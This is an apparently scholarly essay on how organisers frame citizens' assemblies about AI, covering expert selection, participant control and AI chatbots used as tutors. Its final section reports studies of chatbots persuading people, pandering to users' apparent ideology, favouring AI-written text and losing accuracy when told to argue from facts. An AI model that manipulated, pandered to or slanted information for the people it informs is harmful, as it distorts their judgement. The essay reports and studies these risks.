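Organisers could instead divide the seats by how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about this risk in several differently worded questions. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8 and 51.4 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of consequences as serious as human extinction. These researchers would get three seats at the lower figure and four at the higher one. On one question, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. A minority of very worried researchers pulled up the mean, and the number of seats they get would not show how worried they are.

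It is also unclear whose opinions should count. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many experts highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the central concepts of AI safety, and that the least worried experts were the least familiar with them. Counting only safety specialists would not solve the problem, because people who already worry about catastrophe are probably more likely to enter that field.

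Some critics would reject the assembly's question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their view that speculative catastrophes distract people from the discrimination, privacy and labour problems that AI already causes. A University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the answers as "a very different story" from the familiar one about existential threats. If these critics are right, no division of the eight seats would correct the question's framing.

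The case for including several disciplines is that experts worry about very different catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick their top three concerns from 24 risks. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 percent of their lists, followed by the centralisation of power on 23.5 percent. Random choices would have put each risk on 12.5 percent. Lived experience is harder to include because nobody has lived through these catastrophes, and people such as nurses and evacuees know only about disasters that resemble them in some way.

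The four panels would probably prompt different discussions. Equal time and proportional weight both make the pace of AI development the main issue. Speakers with different interests would be more likely to raise jobs, liability and who pays for safety. The virologist and the nurse might persuade participants that laboratories and hospitals need better protection, and the assembly might barely consider slowing AI. Choosing a kind of balance is therefore a form of framing, even though an organiser could honestly call any of these panels balanced.

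### Advisory committees and open publication

Organisers usually rely on an advisory committee to produce balance and on publication to let outsiders check it. Members with opposing views are meant to read the draft briefing and speaker list and notice omissions that hurt their own side. ClimateXChange (2023), a Scottish research centre, calls the composition of such a committee "critical" because the committee sets the scope of the evidence.

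The *Draft citizens’ assembly standards for comment* requires an independent advisory group to review the main decisions about the agenda and design. Organisers must publish the group's membership, the speaker lists, the agendas and the briefing materials in full. They must also ask participants afterwards whether the evidence was balanced. Meta's forums would not meet the publication rule because their committee members are unnamed. However, the draft treats it as only "desirable" for the assembly to run at arm's length from the commissioner.

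DemocracyNext expects an independent operator. It also recommends disclosing the funding source, publishing recordings of the speakers, and appointing an oversight group, such as a university or a team of foreign specialists, to settle disputes between participants and the commissioner.

Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, cites these arrangements to answer people who suspect that those in power rig the agenda. It says that experts from all sides design the information, specialists with no stake in the subject check that the group is balanced, and all the evidence goes online.

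Publishing briefings lets critics find slanted ones, but it doesn't show them what the organisers considered and dropped. A list of speakers also leaves out the people who declined and those the committee rejected. The draft standards do not require organisers to list either group, or speakers to declare who pays them.

Organisers often disclose less than the standards require. Roberts, Salamon and colleagues (2022), in *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics*, examined the public reports of 23 British mini-publics on climate change. All the reports gave some demographic information about the participants, but none gave any about the experts. The researchers found no detailed account of how organisers had chosen the experts or the people who oversaw them.

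### How organisers find witnesses

The 2020 study by Roberts and colleagues shows why a committee may not get the panel it wants. It examined three citizens' juries on wind farms, held in different Scottish towns in 2013 and 2014 with 47 participants in total. Each jury heard five witnesses on one Saturday and deliberated on another. Two witnesses supported wind farms, two opposed them and one was supposed to be neutral. The researchers interviewed all seven people who served as witnesses, and compared the juries with nine other projects on energy or the environment.

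A stewarding board picked the candidates, but the organisers had to approach 25 people to find seven witnesses. One of the seven was a board member, because the organisers could find nobody else. They invited several women, but none could attend. The organisers of a Canadian event on electricity had to approach 34 people to find seven.

The Scottish witnesses received expenses but no fee, so people with strong views or a professional interest had more reason than others to come. All three supporters of wind farms worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body. The panel on AI catastrophe could be skewed in the same way, since a researcher who thinks the risk is tiny may not want to give up a Saturday to say so. People who choose to attend events on the subject can differ from researchers in general. Before the talks at a Harvard University event, the audience's median estimate of the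 risk was in the 40 to 60 percent band, compared with 5 percent among researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which describes the event, attributes the gap partly to self-selection.

Jurors found the neutral witness's introduction helpful, but they and other witnesses doubted his neutrality. One complaint was that there was "nobody to cross-examine him". Advocates in Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review had similar doubts about its neutral speakers. A speaker on a contested subject may therefore do more harm when labelled "neutral" than as an open advocate, because participants have less warning of bias and no opponent replies.

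The organisers also had little control over what the witnesses said. They asked to see the slides in advance, but nobody sent any, and some witnesses made unsupported claims. Three later suggested that the organisers should have screened the evidence, though all the witnesses thought their own evidence was sound and other people's was not.

### What participants do with the evidence

Four of the seven Scottish witnesses doubted that the jurors could learn much in a day. The researchers who observed the juries were more impressed. The jurors mostly asked questions to get facts and clear up confusion. In their own discussions, they returned to the witnesses' claims and tried to work out why the witnesses disagreed.

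No witnesses attended the second Saturday. Two organisers served as "information officers" and referred the jurors to a handbook or to the witnesses' presentations when somebody asked or when a misunderstanding affected the discussion. This probably prevented some mistakes, but it also let the organisers tutor the jury with no opposing witness present.

Speakers can influence which subjects participants raise as well as what they believe. The Irish Citizens' Assembly discussed abortion, climate change and other issues between 2016 and 2018. An analysis of its recordings compared 64 expert presentations with 24 question sessions, for which members had prepared in private groups. The more an expert concentrated on one topic, the more attention that topic received in a later session. The statistical model predicted that a topic taking up almost a whole presentation would take up about half of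 a later session. Members responded less to topics that female experts had emphasised.

These results are correlations, and members might have asked about some of the experts' topics anyway. Still, the results suggest that a committee should balance speakers' subjects as well as their positions. If eight speakers on AI catastrophe, four from each side, all discussed engineered viruses, participants would probably ask mostly about viruses.

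### Choosing the choosers

Somebody also has to appoint the advisory committee. In Involve's account, specialists check that the committee is balanced, but somebody has to appoint those specialists too. Gaillard found the same regress in the choice of a debate's question.

No arrangement can end the regress, but some make abuse harder. If a company is the only one appointing the committee, it can leave out its best-informed critics without anyone noticing. It would have less freedom if known opponents could each nominate a member, or if the operator drew members by lot from a published list of qualified people. With a published list, critics could point out who was missing.

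Participants can also choose the experts themselves, an approach that Roberts and colleagues rank above selection by a committee or a commissioner. But newDemocracy's *Choosing Expert Speakers* (2017) warns that people tend to want experts who confirm their views.

### Missing positions and one-sided evidence

A committee of recognised opponents is good at noticing when one side's argument is missing, but it can overlook positions that neither side holds. For example, an AI company may want to continue development and a safety group may want to slow it, while both expect a few companies to keep control of the technology. Neither would complain if the panel left out someone who wanted public ownership of the most powerful systems. All the Scottish witnesses disliked the two-sided debate format, most of them because the issue had more than two sides.

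Organisers could reserve a panel seat for a proposal submitted through an open call, or ask every speaker to describe a serious option that nobody on the panel supports. Some scholars would let anyone give evidence. But participants have limited time, so somebody would have to choose among the submissions, and that person would have much of the power that the open call was meant to remove.

Equal time can also mislead participants when the evidence is one-sided. If an opponent of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine got as long to speak as a doctor, participants might conclude that scientists are divided. James Fishkin has observed that participants feel freer to examine an issue for themselves once they learn that experts disagree. This helps with open questions, but it could encourage participants to dismiss strong evidence on settled ones.

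A sensible compromise is to weight views on questions of fact by the share of experts who hold them, and to give each side equal time on disagreements about values. If nine out of ten engineers agree that users can talk a chatbot out of its safety rules, a panel should hear that. Their agreement would not justify giving them nine-tenths of the time to discuss how much freedom users should have. Experts disagree so widely about catastrophic risk from AI that equal time would not create a false impression of controversy, though it could exaggerate the support for an unusual position.

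### Experts inside the companies

Company staff may be the only people who know how an unreleased model works, just as one engineer alone knew how the flight agent worked. Participants may learn too little if organisers leave these staff off the panel, but staff who join it may present the company's case as expert evidence.

However, employees do not always speak for their employers. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development.

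Jacob Coxon announced in September that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports a similar warning from a researcher still at Anthropic.

Insiders who speak against their employer's apparent interest deserve some extra credibility, but the interests involved may be more complicated. A warning about dangerous AI implies that the company's product is powerful, and a slowdown that binds everyone could suit the companies already in the lead. People who sign statements or resign are not a random sample of the staff. Organisers could invite one current employee to explain how the models work, one former employee, and an outside researcher who has tested the models. The former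 employee might speak more freely, but would know less about the newest systems and might still be under a confidentiality agreement.

### Disclosure, cross-examination and rival briefings

*Disclosure of interests* takes little effort, and participants can hardly judge a speaker's motives without it. It should cover employers, shares, research grants, paid advice and any agreement that limits what the speaker may say. The organisers of the European panel on virtual worlds, for example, could have told participants that the Renault video was promotional.

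Disclosure is less useful for deciding what to believe. A participant who learns that a speaker owns shares in an AI company knows to be careful but doesn't know which statements to doubt. The Scottish witnesses disagreed about whether an allegiance was a sign of valuable expertise or of bias. Industry witnesses felt accountable for what they said, and some non-academics called academics "loose cannons". Disclosing interests also would not have revealed that the five security engineers in the earlier thought experiment had shared training.

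Cross-examination can reveal more if the questioner knows the subject well. The Scottish witnesses spoke for 10 to 15 minutes and then took questions for about 20. The jurors asked sensible questions, but lay people will struggle to notice what an answer leaves out. When the engineer for the flight-booking agent says that double payments are "rare", a rival expert might ask how many customers never noticed the second charge, and the engineer would have to answer, refuse or lie in front of the panel.

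Cross-examination has drawbacks too. Several Scottish witnesses had not expected such adversarial questioning, and a reputation for harshness could make witnesses even harder to recruit. Cross-examination may also favour speakers who are quick and charming. If the company holds the only records of double payments, the rival expert cannot check the engineer's answer, so organisers would have to obtain the records before the hearing.

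*Rival briefings* by opposed parties give each side time to check the other's claims. Organisers could use the following procedure:

1. Each party gets the same budget and the same number of pages.
2. The parties exchange drafts and mark every claim they dispute.
3. Each party writes a short reply to the other.
4. An independent editor lists the facts that both accept and the disputed claims, with the evidence for each.
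5. Participants read both briefs, the replies and the list before their first discussion.

The list of accepted facts would probably be the most reliable part, since opponents have little reason to concede a fact that hurts their case unless the evidence for it is good. Equal budgets matter because money can buy a more persuasive presentation. One Scottish witness complained that industry groups could produce "slick presentations" that voluntary groups could not match.

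Druckman and Nelson's mixed groups suggested that rival briefings reduce framing, but the groups were too small to settle the matter. Organisers may also have to recruit one side themselves, even for a ballot measure. At a Citizens' Initiative Review in Jackson County, Oregon, in 2014, 20 citizens spent four days on a proposal to ban some genetically engineered crops, and heard three advocates for it and two against. The supporters came from the official campaign, but the organisers had to find the opponents themselves, and a company in that position could pick weak ones.

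Rival authors can also overlook the same issue. If two manufacturers of AI glasses wrote the competing briefs, a third brief from a group representing bystanders would be more useful than another round of replies.

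## Participants' control over experts, information and agenda

Participant control is the power of deliberators to choose or change their experts, information, agenda or remit. For example, a panel on AI glasses that noticed nobody was speaking for bystanders could ask to hear from some, if the organisers had given it that right. Participant control lets deliberators make some of the choices that even a well-balanced advisory committee would otherwise make for them.

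### From asking questions to setting the agenda

The table lists forms of control from weakest to strongest. Its examples use a hypothetical case in which a company has asked a panel when its AI glasses may record.

| Form of control | What it can correct | What the organiser still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Putting questions to experts | A point that participants misunderstood | Who is there to answer |
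| Requesting further information | A gap that no speaker can fill, such as how often people complain about being filmed | Who looks for the answer and how they word it |
| Choosing experts | A line-up that leaves out a group, such as bystanders | What participants know when they choose, and often the list of names |
| Adding or rewording options | A missing rule, such as letting bystanders block a recording | Which additions fit the remit, and how to count the votes |
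| Changing the remit | A question that takes the product for granted | Whether to act on an answer to a question it did not ask |
| Setting the agenda of later panels | A subject that no commissioner wanted to raise | The budget and, usually, the response |

Roughly speaking, each stronger form of control lets participants reopen a decision that organisers normally make earlier. But even a strong right gives participants little control if it comes too late or somebody can overrule it. Members of the British climate assembly got their chance to propose additions near the end. In Collective Constitutional AI, a research team could remove the statements that participants wrote.

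newDemocracy warns that people tend to want speakers who confirm their views, which is a risk when members choose the experts. Suppose 60 of 100 members favour strict limits on the glasses, 40 oppose them, and each side wants speakers who agree with it. If everyone votes for eight names and the top eight win, the 60 choose every speaker. If each member instead has a single vote that can transfer to their next choice, the 60 get five speakers and the 40 get three. An organiser who lets members choose the experts can therefore still influence the line-up by choosing the voting rule.

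### The Dutch climate assembly

The Netherlands gave a citizens' assembly several of these powers in 2025. The organisers invited 70,000 people, 4,071 signed up, and a lottery picked 175 who together resembled the population in age, education, region and opinion of climate policy. They met seven times between January and September. Ministers asked them how the country could eat, use things and travel in ways that are better for the climate. The members themselves wrote the final report, the Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat's *Advies*. The report quotes a rule in the assembly's founding decree that let members pose and answer further questions if they thought this would help.

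Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik report in *The Experts the People Want* that members decided "as much as possible" which information they wanted and which experts and interested parties to invite. The Dutch interior ministry commissioned an independent evaluation and summarised its first findings in *Reflectie op instrument burgerberaad*. The evaluators found that members had a relatively large say over information and experts, and that the organisers matched the supply of knowledge to what members needed at each stage. Almost all members felt the crucial parts of the process were truly their own.

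The organisers still supplied the initial information. At the meetings, the assembly's chair presented scientific findings, existing policy, and the views of businesses, civil society groups and professions such as farming. Civil servants explained where the government had room to act. Members had met for two weekends before 8 March, the date set for them to talk to experts they had chosen.

In *Met het Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat misleidt de overheid de burger*, a hostile column written before the first meeting, Bergkamp complained that the government had a monopoly on the information and pointed out that outsiders had no procedure for sending material to the members. The complaint about a monopoly is too strong, because the assembly went on to choose many of its own experts, though it has some force for the opening weekends. The lack of a procedure was a real gap, because members could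 hardly request a report they did not know existed.

Members also wrote that politicians had asked the question, but that they themselves would decide how broadly to read it and what to do with it. They disagreed about whether their advice had to be strictly about climate. In the end they "peeled off" the climate label and looked for policies that would be worth having anyway. They even considered a proposal to put all government ministers in one building.

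None of this shows that choosing experts changed the advice, because no second assembly considered the same question with experts picked by the organisers. The finding about ownership concerns how members felt, and members who chose from a slanted list could feel just as much in charge.

### Whether control raises public trust

Control over experts might also matter to people outside the assembly, who may suspect organisers of steering it. Jacobs and colleagues designed a survey experiment around the Dutch assembly to test whether knowing about members' influence makes the wider public trust the experts' information more. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, read that citizens had decided which information they received and which experts came. The other half read only that experts had informed the participants. The abstract describes this design but reports no result.

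The second description leaves out who chose the experts, so some readers may assume that the government did, and others that a neutral body or the members did. If the two groups trusted the experts equally, it might be because respondents do not care who chooses, or because many guessed that the members chose. A third description, stating that the organisers picked the experts, would help separate these explanations.

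Even a large effect would show only that participants' control makes an assembly look more trustworthy. A panel that invited only its favourite speakers might win more trust while hearing worse evidence. The gain in trust would also reach few people if the public had never heard of the assembly. The Dutch interior ministry reported that only a small part of the population knew the Dutch assembly existed, and fewer knew its recommendations.

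### Narrowing a broad remit in two steps

Dutch members received a very broad question and had to decide for themselves how to approach it. Mellier and Capstick propose a more orderly method in *Who holds the power?* (2024), a briefing from CAST, a British research centre on climate and social change. They argue that too narrow a scope gives an assembly's convenors too much power, often without anyone noticing.

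In their two-stage approach, members first learn how the parts of a subject connect and what political and economic trade-offs it involves. They use this knowledge to narrow the scope, then decide the remit and the process, and only then work on recommendations. For AI, a commissioner might start with "AI that records people in public". After a first briefing, the members could settle on "When may somebody's glasses film people who have not agreed to it?", a question the maker of the glasses would be less likely to choose.

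This method could correct a question that presupposes the product, and it could also have helped the Dutch assembly. The evaluators concluded that the assembly's question was too broad in practice, although the cabinet and parliament had tried to avoid that. The members wrote that it was hard enough to occupy three assemblies. With a formal narrowing step, they could have chosen travel and covered it thoroughly, but the members who cared most about food would have lost their subject to a majority vote.

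The first briefing matters a great deal under this approach because it influences the question as well as the answer. CAST wants this stage to raise the chances of "genuinely transformative recommendations". However worthwhile that aim may be, it favours a certain kind of verdict before the members have met. A company could use the same two stages to make modest recommendations more likely, with a first briefing about engineering costs.

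A commissioner can also ignore a remit that it did not write. In CAST's example, members of the French climate assembly were open to economic models that do not depend on growth, but President Macron dismissed the idea. A commissioner could at least say at the start which decisions it has the authority to make, so that members know when they are going beyond those decisions.

### Standing bodies that set agendas

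Even members who rewrite their remit usually begin with a subject that somebody else chose. In 2019, the parliament of Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, gave citizens that choice by creating a permanent Citizens' Council. The region has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, and the council has 24 members, who each serve for 18 months. They choose the subjects for separate citizens' assemblies and monitor what politicians do with the results. Politicians can suggest subjects, and so can residents who collect 100 signatures. Early assemblies discussed care work, inclusive education and housing.

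A standing council can return to a subject that an earlier panel found missing, which a single panel cannot do once it has disbanded. A lottery picks the council's members from people who have already sat in an assembly, so they have seen how a briefing or a choice of speakers can direct a discussion, even if they know nothing about the next subject.

Under this arrangement, politicians still make the final decision, although they have to explain why they reject a recommendation. The region's limited powers also restrict what the council can achieve. The council could ask an assembly about AI in local schools, but the regional parliament could not take AI glasses off the European market. CAST favours permanent chambers partly because it doubts that any one-off assembly can deal with a problem as large as climate change, and the same doubt could apply to AI.

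An AI company could copy part of the Ostbelgien model. After each forum, it could draw 24 participants by lot to form a council that picks the next forum's question. The council might choose romantic chatbots when the company wanted to hear about shopping agents. But the company could abolish the council quickly and without telling anyone, whereas Ostbelgien's parliament would have to change its own law in public.

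### Participant control in deliberations about AI

Britain's People's Panel on AI took a different approach to tutoring in November 2023 by sending its 11 members to the AI Fringe, a series of events in London around the British government's AI Safety Summit. Connected by Data had recruited the members from the public. They discussed what they had heard and presented their own recommendations at the end of the week, including a continued national conversation about AI and a system of governance centred on citizens.

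The panel had no fixed list of proposals to rate, so it had more control over the options than Meta's participants did. Most of its tutors were conference speakers addressing people who already worked on AI, and these speakers had little reason to aim their talks at the panel's 11 members. However, the conference programme still determined which subjects came up. The panel was also far too small to represent the country, so its recommendations are better evidence of what lay people can do with such material than of what the British public wants.

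Connected by Data has since helped start a larger project, the Citizens' Track on AI. In March 2026 it held a planning workshop with the ISWE Foundation and the democracy section of the Swiss foreign ministry. According to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026), the organisers wanted to learn from a similar citizens' track on climate, launched at COP30. The project published a white paper on 6 July, as the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) lists its three parts: public involvement in global institutions, local community assemblies, and a link between the two.

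The white paper calls this link a "docking point". Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, summarises docking points as places where the leaders of AI governance commit to hear, consider and engage with evidence from deliberations around the world. Community assemblies could then raise subjects that no government or company had put to them. The leaders would still make the decisions, and presumably would also largely choose which assemblies to take seriously.

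The organisers of the Citizens' Track on AI are also producing a toolkit for the local assemblies, with design workshops scheduled for September 2026 online, in San Francisco and in Washington. A toolkit would help groups that lack the resources to research AI themselves, but it could also give its writers framing power over many meetings at once. If 200 assemblies used the same introduction and reached the same conclusion, they would appear to have reached it independently, even though much of their agreement might come from the introduction.

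Davies also takes a position, warning that AI is on course to be out of line with the public interest and describing local communities as potential "allies for governance reform and action". Reform is a legitimate aim for a campaign, but an assembly's briefing should leave members free to reject it. The toolkit could include several introductions by authors who disagree, and each assembly could be asked to record which one it used.

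### Grading how much control participants have

Existing frameworks cover only part of what these projects offer. The one CAST uses distinguishes three kinds of space. In "closed" spaces, officials decide without the public. In "invited" spaces, an authority asks citizens to take part on its terms. In "claimed" or "created" spaces, less powerful people start a process of their own. Most company forums resemble invited spaces. Community assemblies on AI could be claimed spaces if local people really start them.

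But participants do not necessarily control a process that was started independently of those in power. A campaign group could set up an assembly, write the only briefing and choose every speaker. The assembly's participants would have less control than the Dutch members, whom the government had invited.

The best-known scale of citizen participation is the ladder that the American planner Sherry Arnstein published in 1969. Its eight rungs run from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, with consultation on the fourth. An advisory panel would probably rank as consultation even if its members chose all their experts and rewrote the question, because somebody else makes the decision. A panel choosing among three options written by a company might rank higher if its vote were binding. For judging framing power, it seems better to score control over the deliberation separately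 from influence over the decision.

### The regress objection

One objection to participant control is that people need to know which subjects matter and who understands them to choose tutors well, but they learn much of this from tutors. Somebody else therefore has to choose the first tutors, because the members would be choosing in ignorance. Members of the Dutch assembly, for example, chose experts after two weekends that the organisers had planned.

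The objection is weaker when participants choose individual experts than when they choose fields of expertise. Warren and Gastil's account of trust suggests that a panel with no knowledge of engineering can still find out that a security engineer works for the maker of the glasses. But it will not ask for a specialist in recognising faces from blurred video if nobody has mentioned that software can do this.

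Participants can also start from their own values. Goda Perlaviciute, who sat on the Dutch assembly's scientific board, has proposed treating citizens as experts on their own values, according to EP Groningen's *Values rise to the top in Dutch national climate citizens assembly*. Kitcher similarly holds that ethics has no experts. Someone who would hate to be filmed outside a clinic can ask, without a tutor's help, who might film them there and what would happen to the video. This approach works for harms that people can imagine, but less well for those that only specialists have seen.

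Despite the regress, participants who choose their own experts can still correct some of the organisers' omissions. Suppose ten subjects bear on a decision and the first briefing covers six. If the experts whom members then choose reveal two more, the panel ends up with eight. The organisers have still influenced how the panel reached those eight, but their omissions do less damage than if the panel had stopped at the first briefing. Participant control fails when the first briefing gives members no clue to what is missing, so the aim should be a briefing whose gaps members can discover.

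#### A varied first briefing

A first briefing can favour breadth over depth, because members will have time to go deeper later. Ten speakers from different fields and interests could each talk for five minutes and name a question the panel should investigate and a critic it should hear. The critics' names would matter most, because they could lead the panel to people outside the organisers' contacts. Somebody would still have to choose the ten speakers, but one slanted speaker would have much less influence than the sole author of a long briefing.

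#### Late changes of expert

Organisers could also leave two of eight expert places open until members have discussed what they heard and know more about what they still need. If the participants in the Belgian panel on AI, rather than its organisers, had asked for different experts in the last session, the change would have been much harder to describe as steering. Late speakers have an advantage, because members remember them best and experts who disagree with them may have gone home, so organisers should keep time for a reply.

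#### Repeated panels

At the end of a panel, members could list what they wish they had been told on the first day, and the organisers could give that list to the next panel. Over several rounds, the list should reveal some omissions that no single panel would find. The risk is that former members become tutors whom nobody chose, and pass on their conclusions along with their questions.

Organisers could also run two panels at the same time, give each a different first briefing, and then let each choose its own experts. If the panels asked for much the same experts and reached similar verdicts, the first briefing probably mattered little. Requests for different experts would be evidence that the briefing had shaped the panels' choices and so weakened participants' control over them.

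### What control costs

The most obvious drawback of giving participants this control is the time it takes. Dutch members said repeatedly that they had put in many more hours than planned, and the evaluators thought the organisers had too little time as well. Choosing experts also requires a gap between meetings, because finding willing witnesses can be slow, as it was for the Scottish juries on wind farms. Dutch members had four weeks between their second meeting and the one with experts. A weekend forum could use a simpler method, such as letting participants choose four speakers from 12 who had already agreed to be available online.

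Letting participants choose their experts also makes results harder to compare between panels. Suppose an American panel on AI glasses invites privacy lawyers, and an Indian panel invites doctors who use the glasses in surgery. If the Indian panel ends up more favourable to the glasses, the difference might come from national values or from the speakers. A deliberative poll with fixed materials largely avoids this problem.

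Organisers could keep a core of fixed survey questions and let participants add others. They could also let some randomly selected small groups choose their own experts, and assign experts to the rest. This would weaken some comparisons between countries, but it would measure how participants' control affects a verdict, which the Dutch assembly could not do.

Commissioners may also find the result less useful. The Dutch question involved several ministries, and only 13 of the members' 23 recommendations reached the required 75 percent majority. In *Kennisactiviteiten voor debat over advies Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat en kabinetsreactie*, three members of parliament, Klos, Kröger and Teunissen (2026), counted 82 more detailed proposals in the advice. The cabinet accepted 41 and postponed a decision on 18. Half is a respectable share for an assembly that interpreted its question so freely,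 though the count gives minor adjustments and major reforms equal weight.

Usefulness to the commissioner is also an odd standard when the commissioner's choice of question needs checking. A company that asked a panel when its glasses may record would have little immediate use for the reply "First ask the people they film," but those people might find it very useful, and so might a regulator. The company could still get an answer it can use by asking the panel to address the original question as well, and it could publish both answers.

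## AI systems as tutors

A panel that chooses its own experts may wait weeks for them, but an AI system can answer a participant's question in seconds. Organisers already use such systems, including the briefing chatbot at Meta's wearables forum. The platform that hosts Stanford's online deliberations also does some tutoring. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how its software identifies the arguments a group has discussed least and suggests them privately to individual participants.

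### Five ways to inform a panel

Suppose a panel has to decide whether companion chatbots should end conversations after an hour. The organisers could use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in several ways.

The simplest way to use an AI system as a tutor is to have it draft the briefing. An organiser writes instructions, the model writes a draft and people edit it. The developer's choices influence what the model emphasises when the instructions don't specify it, such as whether loneliness comes before dependence. Reviewers can at least read the draft before any participant does.

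A model can also use a vetted set of documents to answer questions. Software splits the documents into passages, finds those that seem relevant to a question and gives them to the model, which writes an answer with citations. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for 3,653 documents on AI law and policy. In a test, the system found on average 83 percent of the passages relevant to a question, so an answer could miss an important exception. The model supplier's content filter also blocked four of the 360 test questions. A supplier can therefore limit what a panel may ask even if the organisers chose every document.

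If the model searches the web, nobody vets the sources in advance, and a search company's ranking partly determines what it reads. The experiment on AI summaries in search results mentioned earlier also found that summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle. Summaries can also pick up a source's slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that 9 percent of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets got right-leaning summaries, while 1 percent got left-leaning ones. Overall, though, the summaries reduced political bias.

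An AI system can interview each participant before the group meets, so that the first person to speak doesn't influence everyone else's opening view. But the interviewer also teaches participants through its questions. Asking "Have you ever stayed up too late talking to a chatbot?" brings dependence to mind, while asking "Who do you talk to when you can't sleep?" brings loneliness to mind. Which follow-up question a participant gets depends on how the maker trained the system and what the organiser instructed it to do.

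A model can simulate the views of people who are absent from a deliberation, such as teenagers who use companion chatbots. AI-Voyager offers "lenses" that explain a law from the viewpoint of, for example, a civilian or a policymaker. Gaikwad and colleagues do not claim that the lenses represent real groups, and they cite research in which models misportrayed the identity groups they stood in for and flattened the differences within them. Organisers might also decide that they needn't invite a lonely teenager if a model can imitate one fluently.

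### A model that teaches people about models

A chatbot tutor has an unusual conflict of interest when the subject is how chatbots should behave, because its maker may earn more if the panel rejects the one-hour limit. An engineer who works for the maker has the same conflict, but participants can see whom the engineer works for and allow for it. A chatbot tutor is also a sample of the product, so if it is patient and kind for an hour, participants may conclude that chatbots are good company, even if it describes the risk of dependence fairly.

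There is some reason to expect AI companies to steer opinion on issues in which they have a stake. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, chose universal basic income (UBI) for their experiment partly for this reason. A non-profit chaired by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has studied UBI as a response to unemployment caused by AI, whereas AI companies have no evident stake in abortion. AI companies have a much more direct stake in rules for chatbots than in UBI.

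A model might favour AI even if its maker did not intend it to. In one experiment in *AI–AI bias*, language models chose which of two films to recommend from plot summaries alone, and tended to pick the film whose summary a language model had written. This preference is about prose, so it is weak evidence that a model would favour AI on policy. The preference matters more if organisers use a model to sort written submissions, because people who wrote their own could lose out to people who used a chatbot.

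### Training, instructions and documents

Slant in a chatbot's answer can come from its training, from its instructions or from the documents it draws on.

An AI system's maker controls its training. In a Yale experiment, 1,912 people read either Wikipedia's account of two historical events or a summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The summaries were accurate, but the default versions, which the researchers had not asked GPT-4o to make persuasive, still moved readers towards more liberal opinions. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) stresses that nobody intended this influence.

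The organiser of a deliberation usually writes the AI tutor's instructions, though the system's maker may have added some. Velez and colleagues told a chatbot either to present social media positively or to give a balanced account, and paid 2,922 people to discuss the subject with it. The positive instruction moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and the difference was 0.101 three weeks later. *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (UW News, 2025) describes a University of Washington study in which deliberately biased chatbots often swayed people by changing how a topic was framed.

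The documents a chatbot draws on can be slanted even if the model and its instructions are not. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with its own model. Many pairs were similar, but where they diverged, Grokipedia leaned further right. A chatbot that answered faithfully from either encyclopedia would pass on that encyclopedia's emphasis.

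Participants see only the finished answer, so they can't tell how much of it comes from the model's training, its instructions or the documents it was given. Organisers can test this by asking the same questions repeatedly while changing only the model, only the instructions or only the documents. They can also publish the instructions and documents for critics to read. They can't publish the training in the same way, so outsiders have to infer its effects from the answers.

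Participants tutored by a chatbot may not all get the same briefing. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes an audit of whether ChatGPT and Grok describe politics differently to users who seem to have different ideologies. If a tutor did this, each participant could leave with a different set of facts and more confidence in what they already believed. An advisory committee can't check the conversations in advance, so the organisers would have to save them all and review a sample.

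### How far chatbots move opinions

The largest experiments tested chatbots that were trying to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. Models prompted simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Those prompted to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than those prompted to use storytelling or moral appeals. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than a point. More than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

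A good tutor is also supposed to supply facts and evidence, so an organiser can't remove the influence just by asking for facts. The tutor's claims may also be wrong. Across the study, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but instructing a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts cut its accuracy from 78 to 62 percent. By the study's estimate, the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with 29.7 percent of its claims inaccurate.

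The chatbot's influence does not seem to have come from its false claims. When the researchers told a model to make facts up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Fact-checking would therefore give participants better information, but would probably not reduce the chatbot's influence much.

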